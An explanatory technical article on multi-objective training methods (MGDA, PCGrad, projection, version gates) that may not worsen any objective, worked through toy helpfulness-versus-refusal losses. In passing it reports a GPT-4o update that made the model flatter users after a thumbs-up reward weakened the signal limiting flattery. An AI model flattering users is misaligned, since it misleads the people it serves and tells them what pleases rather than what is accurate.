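# Path dependence when training only accepts updates that hurt no objective

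## Several training objectives and the rule that none may get worse

Multi-objective optimization is the branch of mathematics that deals with improving several quantities at once when improving one may worsen another. Machine learning needs it whenever a single model has several goals, such as a translation system that serves many languages or a chatbot that should answer questions well but decline to help with a crime. The common approach is to add the goals into one score and train on the total, so that a large gain on one goal can offset a loss on another. Some stricter training methods make only those changes that leave no goal worse off. This restriction, the no-harm rule, protects what a model already does well. But there are usually many points at which no permitted change remains, and which of them training reaches can depend on where it started and on what the model learned first.

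### Parameters, losses and gradients

A language model produces text by calculating with a very long list of numbers, its parameters. The symbol θ stands for the whole list. Training changes θ in small steps so as to lower a loss, written L(θ), a number that is large when the model does badly at some task and small when it does well. An objective is a loss that training tries to lower. (Some systems use a reward to be raised instead, which is a loss with the sign reversed.)

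The running example is a developer who has trained a language model to be helpful and now wants it to refuse harmful requests as well, such as requests for instructions to make a poison. The helpfulness loss L_H measures how far the model's answers to ordinary questions fall short of good ones. The refusal loss L_S measures how readily the model complies with requests it should refuse. Researchers often treat these two aims as conflicting. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) gives helpfulness and harmlessness as its example of a conflict, and its training method uses weights set by the user to determine how much each counts.

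The gradient of a loss, written g, is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, giving the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training moves the other way:

θ_new = θ − η d

Here d is the update direction and η, the step size, is a small positive number. With one objective, d is its gradient. With several, the developer needs a way to combine all the gradients into d, and methods differ mainly in how they do this, as Hu, Ho and Yu (2026) explain in *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization*.

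For a small step, the change in any loss is roughly −η times the inner product of its gradient with d. (The inner product of two lists is the sum of the products of their matching entries.) A step down the refusal gradient g_S therefore changes the helpfulness loss by about −η⟨g_H, g_S⟩. If that inner product is negative, helpfulness gets worse. This is called gradient conflict, and it is common in practice. *NeuronGuard* (2026) reports a negative inner product between the safety gradient and the user's task gradient in a large fraction of steps during fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset.

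A toy model makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose there are only two parameters, x and y, with

L_H = ½(x² + y²) and L_S = ½((x − 4)² + y²).

Helpfulness is best at (0, 0) and refusal is best at (4, 0). At (1, 1), the helpfulness gradient is (1, 1) and the refusal gradient is (−3, 1). They conflict because their inner product is negative (−2). A step of size 0.1 down the refusal gradient lowers the refusal loss L_S from 5 to 4.05 but raises the helpfulness loss L_H from 1 to 1.25. Reducing y to 0 while keeping x at 1 lowers both losses, L_H to 0.5 and L_S to 4.5. When gradients conflict, a small step down one of them raises the other loss, but a step in another direction may still lower both.

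Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), who introduced the PCGrad method in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, define conflict by the angle between the gradients, which amounts to the same test. They stress that conflict does no damage by itself, since the average of the gradients is still a correct direction for lowering the total loss. Conflict does damage, in their account, when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the losses curve sharply. The larger gradient then dominates the step, and the slopes understate how much the step raises the other objective's loss.

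### Pareto improvements and weighted sums

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes no objective worse and at least one better. *Complexity Bounds for Smooth Multiobjective Optimization* (Sampaio, 2025) uses the traditional term, in which the new point dominates the old one. A point that no other point dominates is Pareto optimal, and all such points form the Pareto set. In the toy model, the Pareto set is the line from (0, 0) to (4, 0). Anywhere off that line, some move lowers both losses. On the line, any move that lowers the refusal loss raises the helpfulness loss, and vice versa. Two points on the line can't be ranked until somebody decides how much refusal is worth in units of helpfulness.

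With a weighted sum, the developer makes that decision in advance by picking a weight w between 0 and 1 and training on the single loss (1 − w)L_H + wL_S. An update can then raise one of the two losses as long as the weighted sum falls. In the toy model, the minimum of this sum is at (4w, 0), wherever training begins. Large developers work in broadly this way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's reinforcement learning uses many reward signals, and that the set of signals and their "relative weighting" shape the model's eventual behaviour. The same post describes how this can go wrong. An April 2025 update to GPT‑4o added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

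Gradient-based training can test whether a point is Pareto stationary, which is a local condition. It cannot test for Pareto optimality directly, because that would mean comparing the current θ with every other possible θ. A point is Pareto stationary if some weighted average of the gradients is zero, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. At (1, 0) in the toy model, the gradients are (1, 0) and (−3, 0), and weights of ¾ and ¼ cancel them. Sampaio proves that such weights exist exactly when no direction lowers every loss at first order, meaning judged by slopes alone. *Steepest descent methods for multicriteria optimization* (Fliege and Svaiter, 2000) describes a descent method that needs no weights from the user and converges to points satisfying first-order conditions of this kind. Much of the later work builds on it.

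Pareto stationarity is necessary for Pareto optimality but not always sufficient. If every loss is convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys), a Pareto stationary point minimizes some weighted sum of the losses and is weakly Pareto optimal, meaning that no other point lowers all the losses at once. A weakly Pareto optimal model can still do badly on one objective. For example, a model whose helpfulness loss is already as low as it can go is weakly Pareto optimal however high its refusal loss is, because no change can lower both. Neural network losses are generally not convex, so a stationary point may be far from even weakly optimal.

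For this reason, a trade-off between trained models does not show that they have reached the Pareto set. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained language-model agents for safety, for helpfulness, and for both in various arrangements. Gains in one tended to come with losses in the other, and a straight line accounted for 77% of the variation. But the training data included behaviour from models that were both safe and helpful, and training failed to reproduce that behaviour even when it targeted both objectives at once. The trade-off may therefore reflect a limit of the training method more than a limit on how safe and helpful a model can be.

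### How strictly the rule applies

A protected objective is one that no update may worsen under the no-harm rule. "Worsen" can refer to the slope before a step, the loss after it, or the finished model's test results, and these meanings give quite different guarantees.

The first-order rule constrains only the direction of the step, d. It requires ⟨g_i, d⟩ ≥ 0 for every protected objective i, so that no protected loss rises to first order. Hu and colleagues call such a direction non-conflicting. MGDA steps along the shortest weighted average of the gradients, and PCGrad removes the conflicting part of each gradient. Both build d from gradients alone, so they can guarantee at most that no protected loss rises to first order.

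The finite-step rule requires that no loss be higher after the step than before it, so L_i(θ − ηd) ≤ L_i(θ) for every objective i. The toy model shows why this is harder to meet than the first-order rule. A step from (1, 1) that increases x by t and decreases y by the same amount is at right angles to the helpfulness gradient, so it satisfies the first-order rule. But it raises the helpfulness loss from 1 to 1 + t², however small t is. The increase comes from the loss's curvature, which the gradient at the starting point does not measure.

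Optimizers usually enforce the finite-step rule by backtracking, which means trying a step, measuring every loss, and shortening the step until all of them fall. *Steepest descent method using novel adaptive stepsizes for MO problems* (2025) credits Fliege and Svaiter with an early use of this procedure. In *A New Linear Programming Approach and a New Backtracking Strategy*, Della Santa (2024) notes that a run stops "prematurely" if no sufficiently small step along the chosen direction lowers every loss. In that case, Della Santa accepts any new point that the old one does not dominate. This lets the run continue, but one loss may now rise as long as another falls, which abandons the no-harm rule. Training a network also normally involves estimating gradients and losses from a small batch of examples, so a step that raises no loss on the batch may still raise one on other examples.

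*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) provides some evidence of how much damage gradients fail to predict. It fine-tuned safety-trained models on small sets of harmless examples. Choosing the 100 examples with the least gradient conflict reduced the damage to refusals, but more than 52% of harmful requests succeeded after fine-tuning in every condition. The experiment screened the data and did not constrain each update, so it is a weaker test of the first-order rule than applying the rule itself. The result suggests that low gradient conflict is a poor substitute for measuring refusals.

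The form of the rule most familiar in industry is the version gate. Developers train a candidate model by any method they like, measure it on each protected objective, and then adopt it or keep the current version. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) treats "version acceptance" as a regular stage of training practice. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) gives an example for a model with four billion parameters, in which accuracy on the held-out test suite of every earlier release may fall by no more than 0.05. The gate is the loosest form in one respect, because it restricts only the finished candidate. A protected loss may rise during training and come down again before the test, while a step-by-step rule would have blocked the first rise. It is important that the gate checks each objective separately. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (2021), on improving a decision-making system from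 recorded data, finds that a limit on the weighted sum alone fails to prevent bad outcomes on individual objectives.

One problem with gates is noise. Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026), in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, distinguish a gate that releases a model unless tests detect harm from a stricter gate that requires positive evidence that any harm is within tolerance. They simulated a model with 32 separately scored capabilities, one of which had fallen slightly further than the tolerance allowed. The first gate released the model in 99.7% of trials, and the stricter gate released it in 2.6%. However, in their experiments with real images of digits, the stricter gate kept the old model every time because there was too little test data.

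A gate also needs a fixed point of comparison. Hamm and Zhang (2026) show in *TAME* that if each version may be worse than the one before by up to η (here the tolerance, not the step size), k accepted versions can lose kη in total. In their simulations, one capability fell by 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1 even though every version had passed. Comparing each version with the original, or with the best level so far, stops this drift, but fewer updates pass. Hamm and Zhang studied systems that rewrite their own prompts without changing their parameters, but losses can add up in the same way over any series of releases.

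A rule that no objective may get worse protects only what someone thought to measure. When OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT‑4o, it had safety evaluations that could block a launch, but no deployment test for flattery.

### What "path dependence" means

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the Alignment Forum, defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of training. According to the post, the term covers several related properties that might vary separately, including differences between repeated runs, sensitivity to early interventions, and the survival of circuits (working parts of the network) that formed early. For training with several objectives, it helps to separate three senses of the term, holding the objectives and data fixed in each.

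*Dependence on the starting point* means that the same procedure reaches a different endpoint when it starts from different parameters. Della Santa treats this as routine for multi-gradient methods, which must be run many times from different starting points to explore the whole Pareto set. For a developer who will train only one model, the initial parameters help determine the trade-off between objectives.

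*Dependence on the order of updates* means that the same starting point and objectives give different models when the training stages, or the batches within them, come in a different order. For example, a model taught refusal before helpfulness might differ from one taught helpfulness first.

*Persistence of early behaviour* means that something the model learned early remains at the end of training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* found that safety largely persisted through later training for helpfulness. The paper also raises the possibility that its helpfulness training was ineffective, in which case the result would be weak evidence that safety training lasts. *Entrenchment* is the narrower case in which early behaviour survives because the no-harm rule blocks the updates that would change it.

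The result of training can depend on the order of the objectives without depending on the starting point or preserving anything from the first stage. Suppose we drop the no-harm rule in the toy model and train on helpfulness until L_H reaches its minimum, then on refusal until L_S does. Training ends at (4, 0) wherever it starts. In the opposite order, it always ends at (0, 0). In both cases, nothing from the first stage survives.

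Stopping at a point on the Pareto set is different from getting stuck in a poor local minimum, which can happen with a single objective. In a poor local minimum, training has settled in a shallow valley although a deeper one exists, so the loss is higher than it could be. The toy losses have only one valley each, yet their Pareto set is still a line of possible end points. Sampaio proves the same for a wider family of convex losses that differ only in where they are centred, showing that the Pareto set includes everything between the centres. Stopping at one of these points is not a failure of optimization, because no other point would improve on it for both objectives. The losses of a real network are not convex, so both effects can occur at once, and researchers who get different results from different starts have to work out which they are seeing.

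In the running example, the developer already has a helpful model, adds the refusal objective late, and forbids any rise in L_H. Training on a weighted sum from the same starting point and with the same data could trade a little helpfulness for better refusals, with the amount depending on w. Does the no-harm rule result in worse refusals than a weighted sum would, at a weight the developer would have chosen?

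## How MGDA and PCGrad choose an update, and when they keep the rule

How much the no-harm rule slows a late refusal objective depends on which updates it allows. Methods that follow the same rule can take very different steps from the same gradients. MGDA and PCGrad are two examples, and neither requires the developer to set weights for the objectives.

Moving the best point for refusal in the toy model from (4, 0) to (4, −1) makes MGDA and PCGrad easy to compare. The refusal loss becomes L_S = ½((x − 4)² + (y + 1)²). If training has reached (1, 0), the helpfulness loss is 0.5 and the refusal loss is 5, with gradients g_1 = (1, 0) for helpfulness and g_2 = (−3, 1) for refusal. The gradients conflict, with an inner product of −3, but they don't point in exactly opposite directions, so some steps still lower both losses. Ordinary training on the sum of the two losses doesn't take one of those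 steps. It uses d = g_1 + g_2 = (−2, 1), which has an inner product of 7 with g_2 and −2 with g_1, so a small step of size η lowers the refusal loss by about 7η but raises the helpfulness loss by about 2η.

### MGDA takes the shortest weighted average

Suppose we want the direction in which the slowest-improving loss falls as fast as possible. That means choosing d to maximize

min_i ⟨g_i, d⟩ − ½‖d‖²

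where ‖d‖ is the length of d. The second term is there because otherwise a longer d would always look better. Fliege and Svaiter built their descent method on a problem of this form in 2000. Désidéri presented the method under the name MGDA in 2012, and Sener and Koltun brought it to neural networks with several tasks in 2018.

*Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (Huang and Chen, 2026) summarizes the two steps of the solution as minimax duality. First, the smallest of several numbers is also their smallest weighted average, so we can replace the minimum over objectives with a minimum over weights λ_i that are nonnegative and sum to one. Second, for any fixed weights, the best d is the weighted average of the gradients, Σλ_i g_i, and the quantity above then equals half the squared length of that average. The minimum is therefore reached at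 the weights that make the average shortest, and MGDA steps along that average.

The weighted averages of the gradients form their convex hull, which for two gradients is the line segment between their tips. MGDA finds the point d in the hull nearest the origin and steps along −d. This step keeps the first-order rule because a small move from d towards any gradient g_i stays inside the hull and so can't get closer to the origin, which implies ⟨g_i, d⟩ ≥ ‖d‖². Every loss therefore falls at a rate of at least ‖d‖², unless d is zero, in which case the current parameters are Pareto stationary and MGDA stops.

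With two objectives there is a closed form, which Fernnado, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gradient Bias in Multi-objective Learning*, write as

λ = ⟨g_2 − g_1, g_2⟩ / ‖g_1 − g_2‖²

with λ set to 0 if the formula gives a negative number and to 1 if it gives more than 1. The update is d = λg_1 + (1 − λ)g_2. In the example λ = 13/17, so d = (1/17, 4/17), or about (0.059, 0.235). Its inner product with each gradient is 1/17. Both losses fall at the same slow rate.

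The step is so short because MGDA leans towards the shorter gradient. If the gradients were (1, 0) and (3, 1), which don't conflict, the formula would give λ = 1.4, which is clipped to 1, and MGDA would step along (1, 0) alone. An objective that is nearly finished has a short gradient, so it can slow progress on the others. Hu and colleagues show that a single objective can block most progress under the strict rule. They trained an image classifier on data split among ten clients while an attacker submitted a noisy gradient pointing against one client's. MGDA gave the two opposing gradients weights near one half each, so they nearly cancelled and training made little progress. Capping the weight of any one gradient led to much higher accuracy, but the resulting direction sometimes conflicted with a client's gradient.

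### PCGrad removes the conflicting parts

PCGrad edits the gradients one pair at a time. In the version of Yu and colleagues, each update works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g_i of every objective on the current batch.
2. For each objective i, make a working copy v of g_i and go through the other objectives in random order.
3. If v has a negative inner product with another objective's original gradient g_j, replace v with v − (⟨v, g_j⟩ / ‖g_j‖²) g_j. This removes the part of v that points against g_j. If the inner product is zero or positive, leave v alone.
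4. Add up the working copies and step along the sum.

In the example, the helpfulness copy becomes (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−3, 1) = (0.1, 0.3), and the refusal copy becomes (−3, 1) + 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 1). PCGrad steps along their sum, (0.1, 1.3).

| Method | Update d | Inner product with g_1 (helpfulness) | Inner product with g_2 (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (−2, 1) | −2 | 7 |
| MGDA | (0.059, 0.235) | 0.059 | 0.059 |
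| PCGrad | (0.1, 1.3) | 0.1 | 1 |

The first-order rule allows a range of update directions, and MGDA and PCGrad choose among them differently. Both methods keep the rule here, but PCGrad's step is more than five times as long as MGDA's and favours refusal ten to one.

With two objectives, PCGrad always keeps the first-order rule. After the projections, each working copy is at right angles to the other objective's gradient, so it has no first-order effect on the other loss. It also can't raise its own loss to first order, because projection never turns a gradient past a right angle. If φ is the angle between two conflicting gradients, each loss falls at 1 − cos²φ times the rate it would if training followed its own gradient alone. This factor is a tenth in the example.

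Yu and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem for two convex losses. It assumes that the gradient of the summed loss changes by at most L times the distance moved, and that the step size η is at most 1/L. PCGrad then ends either at the minimum of the summed loss or at a point where the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. When the gradients conflict, each step lowers the summed loss by at least ½η(1 − cos²φ)‖g_1 + g_2‖², where φ is the angle between them. This guaranteed decrease shrinks to zero as the gradients approach opposite directions.

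In the toy model, PCGrad normally stops at a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They are opposed everywhere on the line between the two best points, so PCGrad can stop anywhere on that line, although the summed loss has its minimum only at the midpoint. Yu and colleagues say that real training estimates gradients from small batches, and noisy estimates are unlikely to be exactly opposed. But every point on that line is Pareto optimal, so if noise moves PCGrad from where it stopped, the move hurts at least one objective and breaks the no-harm rule.

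### Three or more objectives

PCGrad's guarantee fails with a third objective, because one correction can undo another. Hu and colleagues give a counterexample with the gradients

g_1 = (1, √3, z), g_2 = (−2, 0, z), g_3 = (1, −√3, z)

where z is a small positive number. Take z = 0.1 and make the projections in the listed order. The first correction puts the working copy of g_1 at right angles to g_2. The next correction removes its conflict with g_3 by adding a multiple of g_3, which itself conflicts with g_2, and the inner product with g_2 drops from 0 to about −1.48. PCGrad makes only one pass, so this conflict stays. The average of the three finished copies is about (0, −0.28, 0.22), and its inner product with g_1 is −0.47. The first loss rises.

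PCGrad produced a harmful step in this example even though the problem was easy. The plain average of the three gradients is (0, 0, 0.1), and ordinary training with it would have lowered all three losses.

Yu and colleagues extend their theorem to more than two convex losses, but they have to assume that the PCGrad direction stays within 60 degrees of the summed gradient. Under the extended theorem, PCGrad reaches either the optimum or a point where every pair of gradients is exactly opposed. Three nonzero gradients can't meet that second condition, because if the first opposes the second and the second opposes the third, the first and third agree. In *Tackling Failure Modes of PINNs and PIKANs Using Conflict-Free Gradients*, Menon, Tezaur and Jagtap (2026) train networks to solve physics equations by splitting a region into parts, with extra losses to make the parts agree where they meet.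 They report that PCGrad does worse in three-dimensional problems with many such boundaries, but their experiments don't establish that leftover conflict is the reason.

The simplest fix is to repeat the projections until no conflict remains, which Hu and colleagues call PCGrad+. Other methods project straight onto the set of directions that conflict with no gradient. A general result in the same paper applies to all of these methods. If the losses are smooth, the step size is suitable, and each update lies in the convex hull of the gradients and conflicts with none of them, training approaches Pareto stationarity. The smallest distance so far between the hull and zero shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t, where t is the number of steps.

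Because d is a weighted average of the gradients, ‖d‖² is the same weighted average of the inner products ⟨g_i, d⟩. None of these is negative, so their sum is at least ‖d‖². The sum of the losses therefore falls by at least an amount proportional to ‖d‖² at each step. Losses can't fall below zero, so ‖d‖ must eventually get close to zero. The hull contains d, so it must also come close to zero, which is the condition for Pareto stationarity. MGDA meets both requirements directly. PCGrad with two objectives meets them after rescaling, since its update in the example, 4g_1 + 1.3g_2, is a positive multiple of a weighted average.

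The result doesn't determine which stationary point a method approaches during training, or how good that point is. Hu and colleagues trained a small network to predict income from census data while limiting two measures of unfairness between groups. MGDA reached 75.7% accuracy with unfairness scores of 61.0% and 7.6%. DualProj, which projects the average gradient onto the non-conflicting directions, reached 79.0% with scores of 54.0% and 6.2%. Both methods keep the first-order rule, but DualProj was more accurate and less unfair on both measures. A developer whose no-harm method produces poor refusals should therefore try another such method before concluding that the rule is the cause.

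### One-sided projection

MGDA and PCGrad treat all objectives alike. A developer who wants to add refusals without losing helpfulness may prefer to protect only the objective that came first. One-sided projection does this. It computes the new objective's gradient g_new and the protected gradient g_p. If their inner product is negative, the update is

d = g_new − (⟨g_new, g_p⟩ / ‖g_p‖²) g_p

and otherwise it is g_new unchanged. In the example, protecting helpfulness gives d = (0, 1). The helpfulness loss stays level at first order, and the refusal loss falls at a rate of 1, compared with 10 for a step along its own gradient.

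One-sided projection protects helpfulness but not refusal. Suppose the developer also wants to keep improving helpfulness and adds g_1 to the projected refusal gradient. The update becomes (1, 1), which has an inner product of −2 with g_2, so refusals get worse. PCGrad avoids this by projecting the helpfulness gradient too.

Some methods relax the projection. *On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the harmless part of the new gradient and a fraction k of the conflicting part. The fraction depends on how precisely the method can estimate each gradient. With k = 0.1, the example's update would be (−0.3, 1), which raises the helpfulness loss at a rate of 0.3 and lowers the refusal loss at a rate of 1.9 instead of 1. The method therefore breaks the no-harm rule whenever k is above zero and the gradients conflict.

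Other methods are stricter than the rule requires. They remove the update's entire component along the protected gradient, even when it is helpful, so the update ends up orthogonal to that gradient. If the refusal gradient were (3, 1), it would have a positive component along g_1, and following it would improve helpfulness at a rate of 3. One-sided projection would leave it unchanged. Exact orthogonality would reduce it to (0, 1), losing all of the improvement in helpfulness and nine tenths of the progress on refusal. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of exact projection when it trains models to stop refusing harmless requests. It removes everything in the update that lies in a "refusal subspace", a set of directions associated with refusing. This may be a sensible precaution if the developer wants refusals to stay as they are. But a result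 from such a method overstates how much progress the no-harm rule prevents, because the method also blocks changes that the rule would allow.

### From a safe direction to a safe step

Real training changes the parameters by a finite amount, using estimated gradients and an optimizer that may alter the direction. Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this in *MCPDisCo*. They apply PCGrad's projection to a language-model agent with one objective for reasoning and another for tool use, and note that the projection does not guarantee steady improvement in either. Their agent completed 26.3% of 95 tasks with the projection and 22.1% without it. The difference is only four tasks, and they describe the results as coming from single runs, so it isn't strong evidence that the projection helps.

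#### Finite steps

If the gradient of loss i changes by at most L_max times the distance moved, a step of size η changes that loss by at most

−η⟨g_i, d⟩ + ½L_max η²‖d‖²

The first term is the first-order improvement, and the second allows for curvature. MGDA's inner products are all at least ‖d‖², so with exact gradients any step size up to 2/L_max increases no loss. PCGrad has no such fixed limit, because it can take a long step that barely improves one of the objectives.

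In the example, the summed loss has L = 2, so the PCGrad theorem allows a step size of ½. That step moves the parameters from (1, 0) to (0.95, −0.65). The refusal loss falls from 5 to about 4.71, but the helpfulness loss rises by about a third, from 0.5 to about 0.66. The summed loss still falls by 0.125, exactly the minimum that the theorem guarantees, so the step satisfies the theorem even though it harms helpfulness. PCGrad would need a step size below about 0.12 to avoid this harm. With a step size of ½, MGDA lowers both losses, though only by about 0.02 each.

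One-sided projection breaks the rule even more easily. Whenever the gradients conflict, its update is perpendicular to the protected gradient, so in the toy model any step, however small, raises the protected loss.

#### Small batches

One-sided projection also leaves no margin for error in the protected gradient. Suppose a batch gives a helpfulness gradient of (1, 0), but the true gradient over all the data is (1, −0.2). The projected step (0, 1) is neutral on the batch but raises the true helpfulness loss at a rate of 0.2. If errors in either direction are equally likely, about half of the steps the projection alters will do some harm.

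Minibatch gradients bias MGDA's update because its weights depend nonlinearly on the gradients. Suppose a model has one parameter, the first gradient is always 1, and the second is 3 on half the batches and −1 on the other half. The second gradient's true value is 1, so MGDA with exact gradients would take a step of 1. It also takes a step of 1 on batches where the second gradient is 3. On the other batches, the segment from −1 to 1 contains zero, so the step is 0. The average step is therefore 0.5, and averaging over more batches of the same size won't remove the bias.

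Fernando and colleagues tested several methods on a two-objective toy problem with random noise added to the gradients. PCGrad, CAGrad (which balances the average gradient against the worst-off objective), and a batch version of MGDA each failed to reach the best trade-offs from at least one of three starting points. MGDA with exact gradients reached them from all three. They propose keeping a running estimate of each objective's gradient and computing the weights from those estimates.

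Noise changes MGDA's direction most when two gradients nearly coincide. Huang and Chen prove that when the gradients are well separated, an error in measuring them changes the direction by at most a fixed multiple of the error. When they nearly coincide, the change can be proportional to the square root of the error, which is much larger for small errors. This threatens the no-harm rule less than its size suggests, because almost any average of two nearly identical gradients lowers both losses. Huang and Chen's own method switches to fixed weights in that case.

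#### Optimizers that change the direction

Developers usually pass d to an optimizer such as Adam, or its variant AdamW, rather than applying it directly. Adam keeps a running average m of the directions it receives and a running average v of their squared entries, and moves each parameter in proportion to m/√v. Parameters with small gradients get relatively larger steps, which often speeds up training. But Adam also changes the update's direction, and the no-harm rule depends on that direction.

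This is clearest at the first step. After Adam's standard correction for starting its averages at zero, m equals d and √v equals the absolute value of d, so Adam turns every nonzero entry of d into 1 or −1. PCGrad's update (0.1, 1.3) and MGDA's (0.059, 0.235) both become (1, 1). The guarantee no longer holds, because (1, 1) has an inner product of −2 with g_2. A step of size 0.1 raises the refusal loss from 5 to 5.21. The effect is less extreme at later steps, because v then reflects many past gradients, but the direction can still change.

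Momentum is a separate source of harm. Hattler, Liu and Thuerey (2026), in *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods*, point out that with the usual settings, m is 90% old average and 10% new direction. If the old average conflicts with a current gradient, a harmless new direction may not correct it. Yu and colleagues prove a version of their theorem for a simpler optimizer with momentum, but it concerns convergence to the same two kinds of end point and doesn't rule out increases in individual losses along the way. This gap between theory and practice is common. For example, *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) proves its theorems for the raw direction d but passes d to AdamW in its experiments, a step it acknowledges its analysis doesn't cover.

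Hattler and colleagues start from ConFIG, which picks a direction at equal angles to all the gradients. They set to zero every entry of Adam's update whose sign disagrees with ConFIG's direction, then rescale the rest. On three physics equations, this improved accuracy by 19% to 28% over ConFIG with ordinary Adam. However, it doesn't guarantee that every loss avoids rising. In the example, ConFIG's direction is about (0.16, 0.99) and Adam's first step is again (1, 1). The signs all agree, so the repair removes nothing and the refusal loss still rises.

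A more direct solution is to project after the optimizer. In *UP-MOPD*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) let AdamW compute its full parameter change, then find the closest change that raises no loss at first order. If AdamW's change already meets that condition, they leave it alone. In the example, this turns (1, 1) into (0.4, 1.2), which improves helpfulness and leaves refusal unchanged. They tested the method by training one language model to imitate both a medical and a general-purpose teacher. The model averaged 60.0 across eight tests, compared with 59.0 when they projected before AdamW and 59.1 without projection. The gaps are small, but projecting before AdamW, as is usual, seems to have gained nothing overall. Zhu and colleagues stress that even the corrected version covers only first-order changes on the current batch.

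It is hard to say how much harm Adam does in a typical run. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) used projection to keep training from changing a model's weights along chosen directions, then measured how much change leaked through AdamW. The largest alignment with any of those directions was 0.061 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that leakage can be minor when blocking a chosen direction. It is weaker evidence about conflicting objectives, because their gradients can change direction during training.

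AdamW also affects where training stops. MGDA's update d is zero at a Pareto stationary point, but AdamW can keep changing the parameters. It shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, whatever the gradients are, and its momentum keeps moving the parameters for a while after d reaches zero.

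## Why the starting point decides where training stops

Even when training uses exact gradients and very small steps, which remove any effect of small batches and Adam, the end point of a no-harm method depends on where training started. The rule itself causes part of this dependence, because it permanently excludes any model that is worse than the starting model on a protected objective. The method causes the rest, because MGDA and PCGrad stop when they reach the Pareto set and don't aim for any particular point on it.

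### The models that remain within reach

Let θ_0 be the parameters at the start and θ_t the parameters after t steps. The finite-step rule requires L_i(θ_{t+1}) ≤ L_i(θ_t) for every objective i. Applying this to each step in turn gives

L_i(θ_t) ≤ L_i(θ_{t−1}) ≤ … ≤ L_i(θ_0)

so every later model lies in the set

R(θ_0) = {θ : L_i(θ) ≤ L_i(θ_0) for every i}

which we can call the reachable set. The proof doesn't depend on how training chooses its steps or on the shape of the losses. It applies to MGDA with a suitable step size, to random changes that a developer keeps only if no loss rises, and to a series of version gates with no tolerance. It doesn't apply to a method that keeps only the first-order rule, because such a method can raise a loss slightly at every step.

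The same argument applies at any later step. R(θ_t) always lies inside R(θ_0), and it shrinks whenever a loss falls. If early training happens to lower the helpfulness loss a long way, the new value becomes an upper limit, and later training can't raise the loss again, even partway, to improve refusals.

Training cannot leave the reachable set, but small steps may not get to everything in it. *GaussianPSL* (2025) describes a problem whose Pareto set has two separate pieces. If training starts where descent leads to one piece, it ends on that piece, and any small step towards the other would then raise at least one loss. A model on the other piece may have low enough losses to belong to the reachable set, but to get there training would have to accept an update that raises a loss.

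Within these limits, MGDA can stop at any Pareto stationary point, because its update is zero there and nowhere else. Ye and Liu (2021) note in *Pareto Navigation Gradient Descent* that the Pareto set for m objectives often has m − 1 dimensions. With two objectives, it is therefore typically a curve, and MGDA can stop anywhere on it.

In the toy model, training on a weighted sum with fixed weights can stop at only one point. MGDA can stop at any Pareto stationary point because it recomputes its weights at every step and, at each such point, finds weights that make the combined gradient zero.

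### Two bowls and three starting points

A symmetric version of the toy model shows how much the starting point can matter. Let

L_1 = (x + 1)² + y² and L_2 = (x − 1)² + y²

so that L_1 is the squared distance to (−1, 0) and L_2 is the squared distance to (1, 0). The Pareto set is the line between these two points. If L_1 is the helpfulness loss and L_2 the refusal loss, a model at (0.8, 1) is already much better at refusing than at helping, with losses of 4.24 for helpfulness and 1.04 for refusal.

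The gradients are 2(x + 1, y) and 2(x − 1, y). When x is between −1 and 1, their horizontal parts have opposite signs, and MGDA chooses the weights that cancel them. The combined gradient is then (0, 2y), so the update moves the point vertically toward the line. From (0.8, 1), MGDA ends at (0.8, 0) with losses of 3.24 and 0.04. Each step multiplies y by 1 − 2η and leaves x unchanged, so any step size η below 1 leads to the same place.

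PCGrad takes a different path. It adds the two gradients unchanged unless they conflict, which happens only inside the circle of radius 1 around the origin. Outside the circle the sum is 4(x, y), so training heads straight for the origin until it meets the circle at about (0.62, 0.78). Inside the circle, projection makes each loss fall at a rate equal to the squared length of its gradient times a factor below 1 that is the same for both losses. The squared length is four times the loss, so both losses fall at the same percentage rate and their ratio stays at about 4.33, its value on entering the circle. Points with a fixed ratio of distances to two given points form a circle, which here has its centre at about (1.6, 0) and a radius of 1.25. PCGrad follows this second circle down to the line and stops at about (0.351, 0), with losses of 1.82 and 0.42.

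Training on the equally weighted sum ends at (0, 0), where both losses are 1. The table shows where each method ends in the limit of small steps from this start, its mirror image, and a much worse start.

| Start | MGDA | PCGrad | Equal weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 1) | (0.8, 0), losses 3.24 and 0.04 | (0.351, 0), losses 1.82 and 0.42 | (0, 0), losses 1 and 1 |
| (−0.8, 1) | (−0.8, 0), losses 0.04 and 3.24 | (−0.351, 0), losses 0.42 and 1.82 | (0, 0), losses 1 and 1 |
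| (8, 10) | (1, 0), losses 4 and 0 | (0.351, 0), losses 1.82 and 0.42 | (0, 0), losses 1 and 1 |

Each loss is convex and has a single minimum, so poor local minima can't explain these differences. Every end point in the table is Pareto optimal.

The reachable set explains some of the difference between the first two rows. From (0.8, 1), the only points on the Pareto set that raise neither loss have x between about −0.02 and 1. From (−0.8, 1), the range is −1 to about 0.02. These ranges overlap only near x = 0, so under a no-harm method the two starting points share almost no possible endpoints.

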